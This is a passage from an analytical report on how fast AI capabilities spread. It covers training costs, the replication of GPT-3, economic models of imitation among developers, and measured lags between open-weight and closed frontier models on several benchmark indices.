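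Scale dependence means that a developer who trains alone waits longer to reach a fixed capability, but not indefinitely, because hardware keeps getting cheaper. A developer who downloads a large model gets the benefit of its scale without paying for the training run. Forethought concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual threefold estimate implies. While runs keep growing, however, it would be hard to stop people from finding better methods, because even a badly built transformer now beats an LSTM by a wide margin.

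### How GPT-3 spread

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced how the shortage of compute affected the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Researchers outside the leading companies could not download an equally good one until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3, and even then they needed Meta's approval. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by then.

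Cottier estimated what the original and the replica had required, with 90% intervals for the costs:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

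The final training run became about seven times cheaper, partly because Meta used newer Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient. In both projects, the final run made up only about a quarter of the total cost, so cost estimates that cover only that run make a model look easier to match than it is. If a developer with $1 million has to spend three quarters of it on experiments, it must wait 15 months longer to match a model when costs fall threefold a year, and six months longer when they fall 16-fold a year.

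Compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. Cottier thought one could partly replace the other. With about $2 million for compute, a team would have needed the skills and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million it could afford mistakes, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models would have been enough. Cottier was 85% confident that only companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes with academic or state partners, had built a publicly known model like GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the means, but were held back by not seeing how useful such models would be.

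Several of these findings are now out of date. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Today there are hundreds of open-weight models, and the best of them trail the leading closed models by months rather than two years. Cottier also found that a lack of ideas had hardly slowed anyone, because most of the important methods were public. The leading developers have since become more secretive, as Cottier expected.

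Cottier recommended that anyone who wants to limit the spread of models concentrate on their development, because even the largest plausible use of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about a fifth as much as developing it. That advice still makes sense for the few companies that train the largest models. It applies less to small developers, who can skip the expensive stage because well-funded laboratories give their models away. Most small developers still cannot train a competitive model from scratch, much as Cottier found.

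### Perpetual catch-up

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) applies this argument to today's open-weight models. Nathan Lambert helps build such models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates. Yet he considers it overblown to announce, as people do every four to six months when a new one appears, that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. In February 2026 their lag behind the frontier was holding steady at about six months, and Lambert thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Once an open model can do a task, the task becomes very cheap, but by then closed models can do something more valuable.

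Two months later, Lambert (2026) explained in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* why the leaders might stay ahead. The abilities people test for change every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT came out, the focus was on chat, mathematics and simple code. It then moved to complex programming and is now shifting towards fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Programming is easier for followers because much code is public and a computer can check whether a program works. Data for the newer fields is more often private.

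Leading American laboratories also pay very large sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on. Followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. The leaders have to keep improving their models, because many of their customers would switch to a much cheaper open model that did the same job.

Lambert is surprised that the open models are so close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources but lead by only "relatively fine margins". That is hard to reconcile with the view that compute alone determines the gap. If a follower had to wait until it could afford the leader's model, a six-month lag would mean that the leader had spent only 1.7 times as much at g = 3, or four times as much at g = 16. Either the leaders' spending advantage is much smaller than Lambert believes, or the followers are getting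 a good deal of help from the leaders and from each other.

The lag may also have shortened since. Raschka's November 2026 figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64 days, well below six months. Lambert would probably attribute part of the difference to the tests, having suggested in April that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do. At that time, open models were far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, and handled long tasks less well. But Lambert also called them strong and said they were not a fundamentally different class of model.

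Lambert's forecast is hardly reassuring about how soon a fixed capability spreads. Followers would still gain each of the leader's present abilities within six to nine months, except those that depend on private data no follower can buy or recreate.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Comparisons of public models measure the lag from a model's release, although the laboratory may have had the model for some time. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for nine months. Both seem to have acted partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Two cases from 2020 and 2021 can't establish how long laboratories wait today, but they show that the delay can be longer than the measured lag between public models.

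Suppose a developer keeps a closed model private for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it two months after that release. The real lag is six months if the open-weight model was released as soon as it was ready, or five if its developer held it back for a month. Public comparisons also leave out models that laboratories never release, so the leaders are probably further ahead than public scores suggest.

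Keeping a model private can also slow its imitators. Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up work on similar models, and that both delays probably slowed their spread significantly. But he guessed that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, another developer would still have made one of the same discoveries after about six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18 months.

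## The case that many developers copying each other set the pace

The best open-weight models may trail by only a few months partly because developers read each other's papers, download each other's models and reuse each other's data. A third view holds that this copying sets the pace, so how long a capability takes to spread depends mainly on how many developers are working on it and how easily each can learn from the rest.

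Economists developed the idea long before language models existed and built several mathematical models of it. Copying speeds up progress in all of them, but the predicted gain from adding more developers varies widely.

### Nelson and Winter's firms

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out the best-known model of firms that compete by innovating and copying in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Each firm follows routines, which are habits of production, investment and research, until it finds something better, rather than comparing every possible method and picking the best. Nelson's *Theorizing About Economic Change* (1995) compares routines to genes, except that a firm can change its own. For an AI developer, a routine might be a recipe for cleaning data and fine-tuning a base model.

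The model runs in periods, and each period has the same steps:

1. Every firm produces with the technique and the capital it has.
2. The market sets a price, which together with the firm's technique determines its profit.
3. Profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink.
4. Some firms search for a better technique, either by trying something new or by copying another firm.
5. Firms adopt the improvements they want to keep, and the next period begins.

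*Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* (Windrum, 2004) describes how firms search for new techniques in the version of the model that Nelson and Winter used to study economic growth. A firm searches only when its rate of return falls below a threshold. Search is local, so the more a technique differs from the firm's current one, the less likely the firm is to discover it. When a firm imitates, its chance of picking a technique is proportional to that technique's share of the industry's output.

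Under this last rule, a new technique spreads slowly at first, because an imitator's chance of picking it equals its users' share of output. The chance is 2% when they produce 2% of the output and 40% when they produce 40%. In another version of the model, a successful imitator always copies the most productive technique in the industry. It then keeps the best of its present technique, the copied one and any its own research has found. This version is closer to AI, where public leaderboards show which model is ahead, although knowing which model is best doesn't give a developer its weights or recipe.

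Better techniques also gain ground because the firms that use them grow. Economists often describe this with the replicator equation, which comes from biology:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of technique i, fᵢ is how well it performs, and f̄ is the average performance of all techniques in use. A technique gains share while it performs better than average. Nelson describes models by Luc Soete, Stanley Metcalfe and others in which this process raises productivity most when firms use techniques of very different quality. Once everyone uses the best technique, copying can't raise productivity further until someone discovers a better one.

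Easy copying can also make firms reluctant to go first. In a 1988 model by Gerald Silverberg, Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Orsenigo, firms improve a promising technology by using it, and some of what they learn leaks to their rivals. An early adopter wins if it learns quickly and little leaks out, but rivals who waited may do better if it learns slowly or most of its knowledge leaks. If every firm waits, nobody realises the technology's potential. Copying may therefore help a discovery spread faster but also make it happen later.

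None of this work gives an estimate in months. The early models showed that innovation and copying could produce realistic-looking industries, but Windrum points out that conventional growth models could reproduce the same broad economic data. The modellers often reported only a handful of simulation runs and rarely checked whether other parameter values would change the outcome. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (1996) had to reconstruct the original simulations for *The Nelson and Winter Models Revisited* because nobody had fully documented them.

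### Copying as contagion

A much simpler model does give dates. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published it in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer goods. Let F be the fraction of developers who have a capability at time t. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the fraction of developers who still lack the capability. The coefficient p is the rate at which a developer acquires it without help from those who already have it, for example through its own research or from an outside supplier. The coefficient q measures copying, which has a larger effect as F grows because there are more developers to learn from.

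If nobody has the capability at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, this is an S-shaped curve. Spread is slow at first because there are few to copy, and slow at the end because few developers are left. It is fastest when F = (q − p)/(2q), which happens at

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

With the commonly cited averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, t* is about 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted. Adoption reaches 10% after 2.3 years and 90% after 11.8.

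These values describe consumer goods, and there is no reason to expect AI developers to share them. A developer can download a new model overnight, while a household may keep its old refrigerator until it breaks. If both rates were ten times higher, spread would be fastest at 7.4 months instead of 6.2 years.

An open-weight release mostly raises p, because developers can download the model without learning anything from one another. If p is 3 a year and q stays at 0.38, half the developers have the capability in less than three months. Spread is fastest on the first day, so the curve has no S-shape. The S-curve probably fits a training technique that passes from team to team better than it fits a model that anyone can download.

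The curve is also hard to forecast from its beginning. Among 300 developers with the values for consumer goods, about 11 have the capability after a year. If q is twice as high, about 13 do, a difference an observer could easily put down to chance. Yet spread is fastest after 6.2 years in the first case and 4.1 years in the second. Early data help a lot in estimating p but very little in estimating q, which matters more later.

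The equation also assumes that all developers are alike, that each can copy from every other, and that each eventually succeeds. Real developers differ in money and skill, and some will never manage to run the largest models, no matter how many others do.

### The best of many attempts

Having many developers helps even before anyone copies, because if they all try different ideas, the best result is likely to be much better than the typical one. Suppose the quality of each attempt is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The chance that one attempt falls below x is Φ(x), so the chance that all N do is Φ(x)ᴺ. The expected best of N attempts is then about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000.

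If the quality of developers' results follows a bell curve, going from 10 developers to 100 raises the best result by one standard deviation, and the next 900 developers add only 0.7. Very good results are so rare that the best of N developers' results improves roughly as √(2 ln N). Adding developers helps more if exceptional ideas are less rare than that. For example, if a result ten times as good is only a hundred times as rare, the best result improves about 1.4-fold every time the number of developers doubles, however many there already are.

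Small developers seem to produce some exceptional results, as Mertens and colleagues found. But the more models people test, the more likely it is that luck produced the top score. If luck on a test varies as much as true quality does, the top-scoring model out of 1,000 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 3.2 if luck had no effect on scores.

The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, but hundreds of small developers fine-tune the same few base models, often on the same public data, so their results are correlated. If half the variation in quality comes from something they all share, the expected best of 1,000 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the long-run average. Between 50 and 60 independent developers would be expected to produce an equally good best result. Copying makes this worse, because developers who all adopt the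 leader's recipe stop exploring alternatives.

A good result spreads only if someone notices it among thousands of uploads and its maker shares the model or explains the method.

### The first of many to succeed

The number of developers also affects how soon the first one succeeds. Suppose 300 developers work independently on the same capability, and each one's time to success follows an exponential distribution with an average of 24 months. Their rates of success add up, as the rates for different routes did in Commey's calculation, so the first success comes after an average of 24/300 = 0.08 months, or about 2.4 days. The median developer succeeds after 24 × ln 2 = 16.6 months, and the last one after about 12.6 years.

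The figure of 2.4 days is far too short for a project that takes two years on average. It comes from using an exponential distribution, which gives a developer who started this morning the same chance of finishing today as one who has been working for a year. Every developer has to collect data, train the model and test it, and having 299 rivals doesn't speed up any of that work.

Suppose, then, that nobody can finish in less than three months. If the average stays at 24 months, the random part of the wait averages 21. The first developer succeeds after

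3 + 21/300 = 3.07 months,

or about three months and two days. The median developer takes 3 + 21 × ln 2 = 17.6 months. Nearly all of the first developer's time is now the minimum build time, so a forecaster would learn more from studying how long a project must take than from counting developers.

The exact distribution of the fastest developer's finishing time matters less. If a developer's chance of finishing in a given month instead rises with the square of the time already spent, and developers still take 24 months on average, the first of 300 finishes after about 3.6 months on average.

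Shared obstacles make a larger difference. Perhaps no small developer can succeed until somebody releases a better base model or a certain kind of chip gets cheaper. Suppose this shared wait takes 12 of the 24 months, building takes at least three more, and the remaining nine depend on each developer's luck. The first developer now succeeds after just over 15 months and the median developer after 21.2.

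A shared obstacle also makes the date much harder to predict. With 300 independent developers, the first success almost always comes within a couple of weeks of the minimum, but if everyone is waiting for the same event, the date is as uncertain as the timing of that event. If the common wait is exponential with an average of 12 months, it has a 37% chance of lasting more than a year and a 14% chance of lasting more than two, regardless of the number of developers.

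Whether the first or the median developer matters more depends on what the first one does with its model. If it publishes the weights, everyone can have the capability immediately. In the version with a three-month minimum, that saves the median developer more than 14 months. If nobody shares, each developer has to wait until it succeeds on its own.

### A moving crowd of leaders and laggards

The calculations so far follow a single capability. In practice the leaders keep advancing while others copy them, and economists and physicists have described this with travelling-wave models. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) places firms on a ladder of productivity. In each period, a firm innovates and climbs one rung with probability a. With probability μ, another firm copies it and moves to the rung where it began the period. The copier may be a newcomer or a firm from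 the bottom of the ladder. The model then removes the least productive firms so that N remain. After a while, the firms climb at a steady average speed and their distribution across the rungs keeps roughly the same shape, like a wave.

Firms advance as a group only if they both innovate and imitate. If they only imitate, the followers eventually catch up with the best firm and have nothing left to copy, while innovation without imitation lets lucky firms pull ever further ahead of unlucky ones. When firms do both, a leader can't stay far ahead for long, because others copy its advances and push the weakest firms out.

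The distance from the leader to the last firm is then about

L = ln N / γ

where γ depends on the rates of innovation and imitation. The reason is that firms thin out exponentially towards the front. At a distance z above the bottom, the number of firms is very roughly N·e^(−γz), and the leader stands where this number has fallen to one. Solving N·e^(−γL) = 1 gives the formula.

For a very large crowd, the speed is the lowest value that the following expression takes as γ varies:

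v(γ) = (1/γ) · ln[1 + μ + a(e^γ − 1)]

The formula for distance also uses the value of γ at that minimum. Suppose that in each period a firm has a 10% chance of innovating and a 10% chance that somebody copies it. The minimum is then at γ = 1.14, where the speed is 0.24 rungs a period, compared with 0.1 for a firm on its own. Copying more than doubles the speed here because each copier starts from a rung that somebody else has already reached.

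A finite number of firms, N, advances more slowly than the limit for an infinite number. The physicists Éric Brunet and Bernard Derrida showed in 1997 that this shortfall in speed shrinks only as 1/(ln N)². In the example, it is about 1.02/(ln N)² rungs a period. With 300 firms, the speed is 0.21 rungs a period, 13% below the limit, and the last firm is about five rungs, or about 24 periods, behind the leader. Halving the shortfall would take about 3,200 firms, and cutting it to a quarter would take 90,000.

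Extra firms add so little because progress depends on the few leaders, and most newcomers join the firms behind them. In this example, having ten times as many firms puts the leaders only a couple of rungs higher.

The numbers for 300 firms are only illustrative. Benhabib and colleagues warn that even 10,000 or 100,000 firms may be too few for the formulas to be very accurate. Mathematicians have proved the speed formula in one special case, and simulations suggest it holds more widely.

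### Why the distance fluctuates

When there are many firms, luck averages out on the lower rungs. If 1,000 firms share a rung and each has a 10% chance of innovating, about 100 of them move up, give or take ten. If only ten firms share it, one moves up on average, and in about a third of periods none do. Few firms are ever near the front, so chance strongly affects how far ahead the leader is. The typical size of these swings doesn't depend much on the number of firms, N, but the leader's average lead grows with ln N, so the swings are larger relative to the lead when there are few firms.

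Occasionally one firm has a long run of successes and pulls far ahead. Other firms copy it, and still others copy the copiers. These imitators survive because they are well ahead of the remaining firms, and they eventually make up a substantial share of the industry. According to Benhabib and colleagues, the time between such episodes grows as (ln N)³, and the time the industry takes to absorb one grows as (ln N)².

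For AI, this suggests caution about short-term changes in the measured lag. A single unusually good model, open or closed, might be enough to move the lag from three months to six and back without any change in how easily developers copy each other.

Imitation may also have to reach a certain strength before it keeps developers at similar levels of capability. Hongler, Gallay and Hashemi (2018), in *Mean-Field Games versus Exogenous Strategies for Cooperative Economic Growth*, study firms whose productivity drifts towards that of more productive firms within a limited range of view. When imitation is weak, random successes and failures spread the firms ever further apart, but above a critical strength the firms advance together. Secrecy at the leading laboratories presumably weakens imitation among AI developers, while published weights and methods strengthen it. Nobody has measured where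 the threshold would lie for AI developers.

The travelling-wave model also keeps the distance bounded partly by removing firms that fall too far behind. That is reasonable for factories that lose their customers, but a hobbyist can keep a two-year-old AI model indefinitely. The travelling-wave model therefore describes developers who are still competing better than it describes everyone who uploads something. In another version by Benhabib and colleagues, firms stay in the industry and can pay to jump past the current leader, which they do once they are far enough behind for the benefit to exceed the cost. The spread between first and last then depends on how much it costs to catch up, so the falling prices and computing budgets in the other two views matter here too.

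### Twice as many developers

Suppose the number of developers rises from 300 to 600 and nothing else changes. The models give these answers:

| Model | Effect of going from 300 to 600 | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson and Winter | More firms search, so discoveries should come sooner, by an amount that depends on the rules of the simulation | Measured rates of search and copying for AI |
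| Bass | None on the fraction who have the capability at any date, if p and q stay the same | Costs, and who can copy from whom |
| Bass, if each developer learns from twice as many others | Fastest spread after 4.1 years instead of 6.2 | Limits on how many others a developer can follow |
| Best of N | Expected best rises from 2.9 to 3.1 standard deviations | Shared base models, and whether the result spreads |
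| First of many, with a three-month minimum | First success comes about a day earlier, and the median stays at 17.6 months | Shared obstacles, and copying after the first success |
| Travelling wave | Progress speeds up by about 3%, and the distance from first to last grows by 12% | Differences in budget and secrecy |

Most of these effects are small. The effect is large only in the version of the Bass model where copying doubles when the number of peers doubles. That version probably overstates the effect, because someone who already follows 300 other developers can't follow 300 more as closely.

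The number of developers may matter more for the capability's public release than for its first success. Suppose only 2% of developers would publish the weights of a model that has the capability. Of 300 developers, six would publish, and the first of those six would succeed after an average of 3 + 21/6 = 6.5 months. With 600 developers, 12 would publish, and the average would fall to 4.75 months. Doubling the number of developers therefore brings the public release forward by more than seven weeks, but the first success by only a day. If three of the original six decided not to publish, the average time to release would rise to ten months.

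This again assumes that the developers succeed independently. If all 12 willing publishers are waiting for the same base model, they may finish at nearly the same time. Doubling their number would then make almost no difference.

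## How long the lag has been

The best open-weight models have usually matched the leading closed ones after two to ten months. Estimates vary widely because researchers use different tests and count from different dates. They are all based on the strongest open-weight models, most of which come from large laboratories, so they show what a small developer can download rather than what it can train.

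### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor yardstick for the lag, because within a year or so the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by using the common scale of Ho and colleagues, which combines many tests. Suppose a model has capability C and a test has difficulty D and slope a. The model's expected score on the test is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

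A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The larger the value of a, the more steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Researchers can therefore compare two models that took different tests.

The index's units are arbitrary (GPT-5 scores 150), but Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

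### Three months, then four

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when closed and open-weight models had reached each level of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023. Open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average gap was 7 ECI points (0 to 14). The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, which they did with DeepSeek-V2, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

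The next estimate, from May 2026, was four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed models had not been clearly better. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The rise from three months to four is not evidence that open models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and the method had changed.

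The estimated lag depends a good deal on what "clearly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, because Epoch AI found that the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months.

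By 1 September 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the gap on the same index had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla. That is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### Other measurements

In another analysis, made after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, analysts measured the lag separately on 17 tests. They set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. This gave about 110 measurements. The lag was four to six months on the nine public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

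Few tests had covered every important model, so the analysts used an AI model to help them judge whether a missing model would have changed the result. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score and may lengthen the measured lag.

In May 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's method resembles ECI but gives all tasks the same slope, and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. On its scale, the odds that GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were about 12 times those for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, although the best open-weight models at the time were Chinese.

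Mozilla used METR's time horizons instead. It found that the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long as the open models' and doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed models needed to grow by that factor:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla calls this a "simplified reproduction". It is probably based on few open-weight models, because METR's latest result for a Chinese model was apparently several months old in spring 2026.

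The most recent figures are Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. They use the Progress Index, a scale in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* that combines the company's own tests much as ECI does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. On the day each model's weights came out, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

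### On a single graphics card

The largest open-weight models need a server that few individuals own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to become available on a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

The card's memory limits the size of the model. It holds 29.8 gibibytes, of which a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 6.6 and other software about 2. The remaining 21 can hold roughly 40 billion parameters if each is compressed to about half a byte. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models below that size and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two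 anonymous answers.

The lag is longest where people judge the answers. Epoch AI suspects that developers tune small models to particular tests, which may explain this. The assumption of 8,000 tokens is also generous, because a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gibibytes of memory for the conversation, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

The estimate is more than a year old. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model that can run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that can run on a single server scored 10 points below. Mozilla did not convert these gaps into months.

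### Why the numbers differ

Analysts can get very different lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks every record-setting open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares that index with ECI just after Kimi K3's launch. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on its own test results and uses a different set of tests for each period. The DeepSeek paper takes its estimate from an article by the Council on Foreign Relations.

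| Open-weight model | Measured on | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 4.3 months |
| | Tests of reasoning (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months, when an updated R1 caught up |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose (CAISI) | About 2 months |
| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| | DeepSeek's estimate in its paper (Council on Foreign Relations) | 3 to 6 months |
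| | Tests that CAISI chose (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| | ECI, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they use different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on public science questions (90% against 91%) and higher on a public mathematics contest (97% against 92%). It was well behind on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 46% against 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

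One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. Closed developers do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do it more. If so, the private tests are a better guide to what the models can do, and the lag on real work may be longer still, because few tests resemble real work.

But private tests also tend to cover different abilities from public ones. In the analysis of 17 tests, reasoning tests had the longest lag, but all three were private, so they don't show whether the secrecy or the subject made the difference. An earlier evaluation suggests that the gap depends on the subject. CAISI (2025) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking within a few points of GPT-5 on general knowledge and science, but it fixed 56% of a set of software faults, compared with 63% for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of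 reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

An average of many tests depends on how much each one counts. Open-weight models are strong at agent tasks and short programming problems. These make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by the count of scaling01, who regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. ECI does not weight tests by hand, and it accounts for how hard each one is.

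Poor hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and use a copy hosted by another company, which may have set it up badly. This could explain part of the lag on private tests. It probably doesn't explain the eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Some private questions have also leaked to closed developers, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

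The choice of release date matters less, but it can add weeks. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, so a lag measured to the announcement is 11 days shorter than one measured to the promised release of the weights. The direction of measurement makes a larger difference. All the lags in the table are measured back to when a closed model first reached the open model's present level. Predicting when others will have today's best closed model requires the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure until they have caught up.

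### The forecast that the lag would reach zero

In June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about summer 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a partly joking piece by Jamie Dborin, the founder of an AI company, fits a straight line to the chart and extends it. On that line, the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026.

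Dborin then challenged the forecast by repeating the calculation for each of the 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On the coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it had grown moderately. The same company's data could therefore support a forecast of no lag by Christmas or of a five-month lag that might be getting longer.

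By Raschka's measure, the lag was 93 days on 3 December. The straight-line forecast was about three months too low, and the flat-average forecast was nearly two months too high. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than either. In mid-June, according to yaroslavvb, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months (about 103 days) behind on the index.

The comparison isn't exact because the 93 days come from the Progress Index. Kimi K3's lag was about half as long on the Intelligence Index, so the straight line may have missed by less when measured on that index, which it was based on. A strict test is difficult because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the Intelligence Index around four equally weighted categories, as Raschka describes.

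The forecast was always sensitive to the choice of models. In yaroslavvb's version of the chart, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. Using GLM-5.2, released less than two months after V4 Pro, as the second point delays that date by half a year, to March 2027.

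A straight line extended through 2027 would also fall below zero, putting open-weight models months ahead of the closed models their developers partly learn from. As long as open-weight developers need a finished model to imitate, the lag can't be shorter than the time it takes to study that model, train a new one and release it. The lag could reach zero only if open-weight developers made the advances themselves or the closed laboratories stopped releasing better models.

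Similar extrapolations still circulate. Mozilla found that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would close the 1.74-fold gap in about 11 months. scaling01 fitted trends to Chinese and American models. The trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but never cross on ECI.

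Forecasts can also predict too late a date. In July, scaling01 estimated from the ECI trend that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Claude Fable 5 scores 160 on ECI, close to Mythos Preview's estimated 161, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. This is a reason to plan for a date well before the central estimate, though it doesn't refute the forecast, since Kimi K3 also did better on Artificial Analysis' measures than on ECI.

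### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the lag halves with each era.

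Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which models are compared. Cloutier and colleagues also report that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. With that comparison, the lag fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to six. They also say that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

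In contrast, the analysis of 17 tests found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since on both public and private tests. The Intelligence Index shows its longest lag with DeepSeek-V3, which came out 25 days before R1. The lag is likely to shrink if the trend starts with V3 and grow if it starts with R1, so neither trend is good evidence of a lasting change.

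Since mid-2024, the lag on public tests has mostly stayed between two and six months, with no dependable trend. The latest releases are near the short end. After Kimi K3's announcement, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the lag had fallen from six to nine months, a range that was debated, to perhaps three to five. On private tests, the lag was around eight months in spring 2026. The private measurements predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether the lag has also shortened on questions that developers can't see.

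To settle the matter, an independent tester would have to keep a large set of private tests unchanged for several years and run every leading open and closed model on it, with the same tools and checked hosting. Even then the answer would come slowly, because each record-setting open-weight model adds only one measurement of the lag. yaroslavvb counted 23 such models up to June 2026, or about eight a year. If individual lags typically vary by two months around their average, the average of eight has a standard error of 0.7 months, and the difference between two yearly averages has a standard error of 1.0 months. The average lag would therefore have to change by about two months from one year to the next before anyone could distinguish the change from chance.

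## What earlier industries and open contests show about copying

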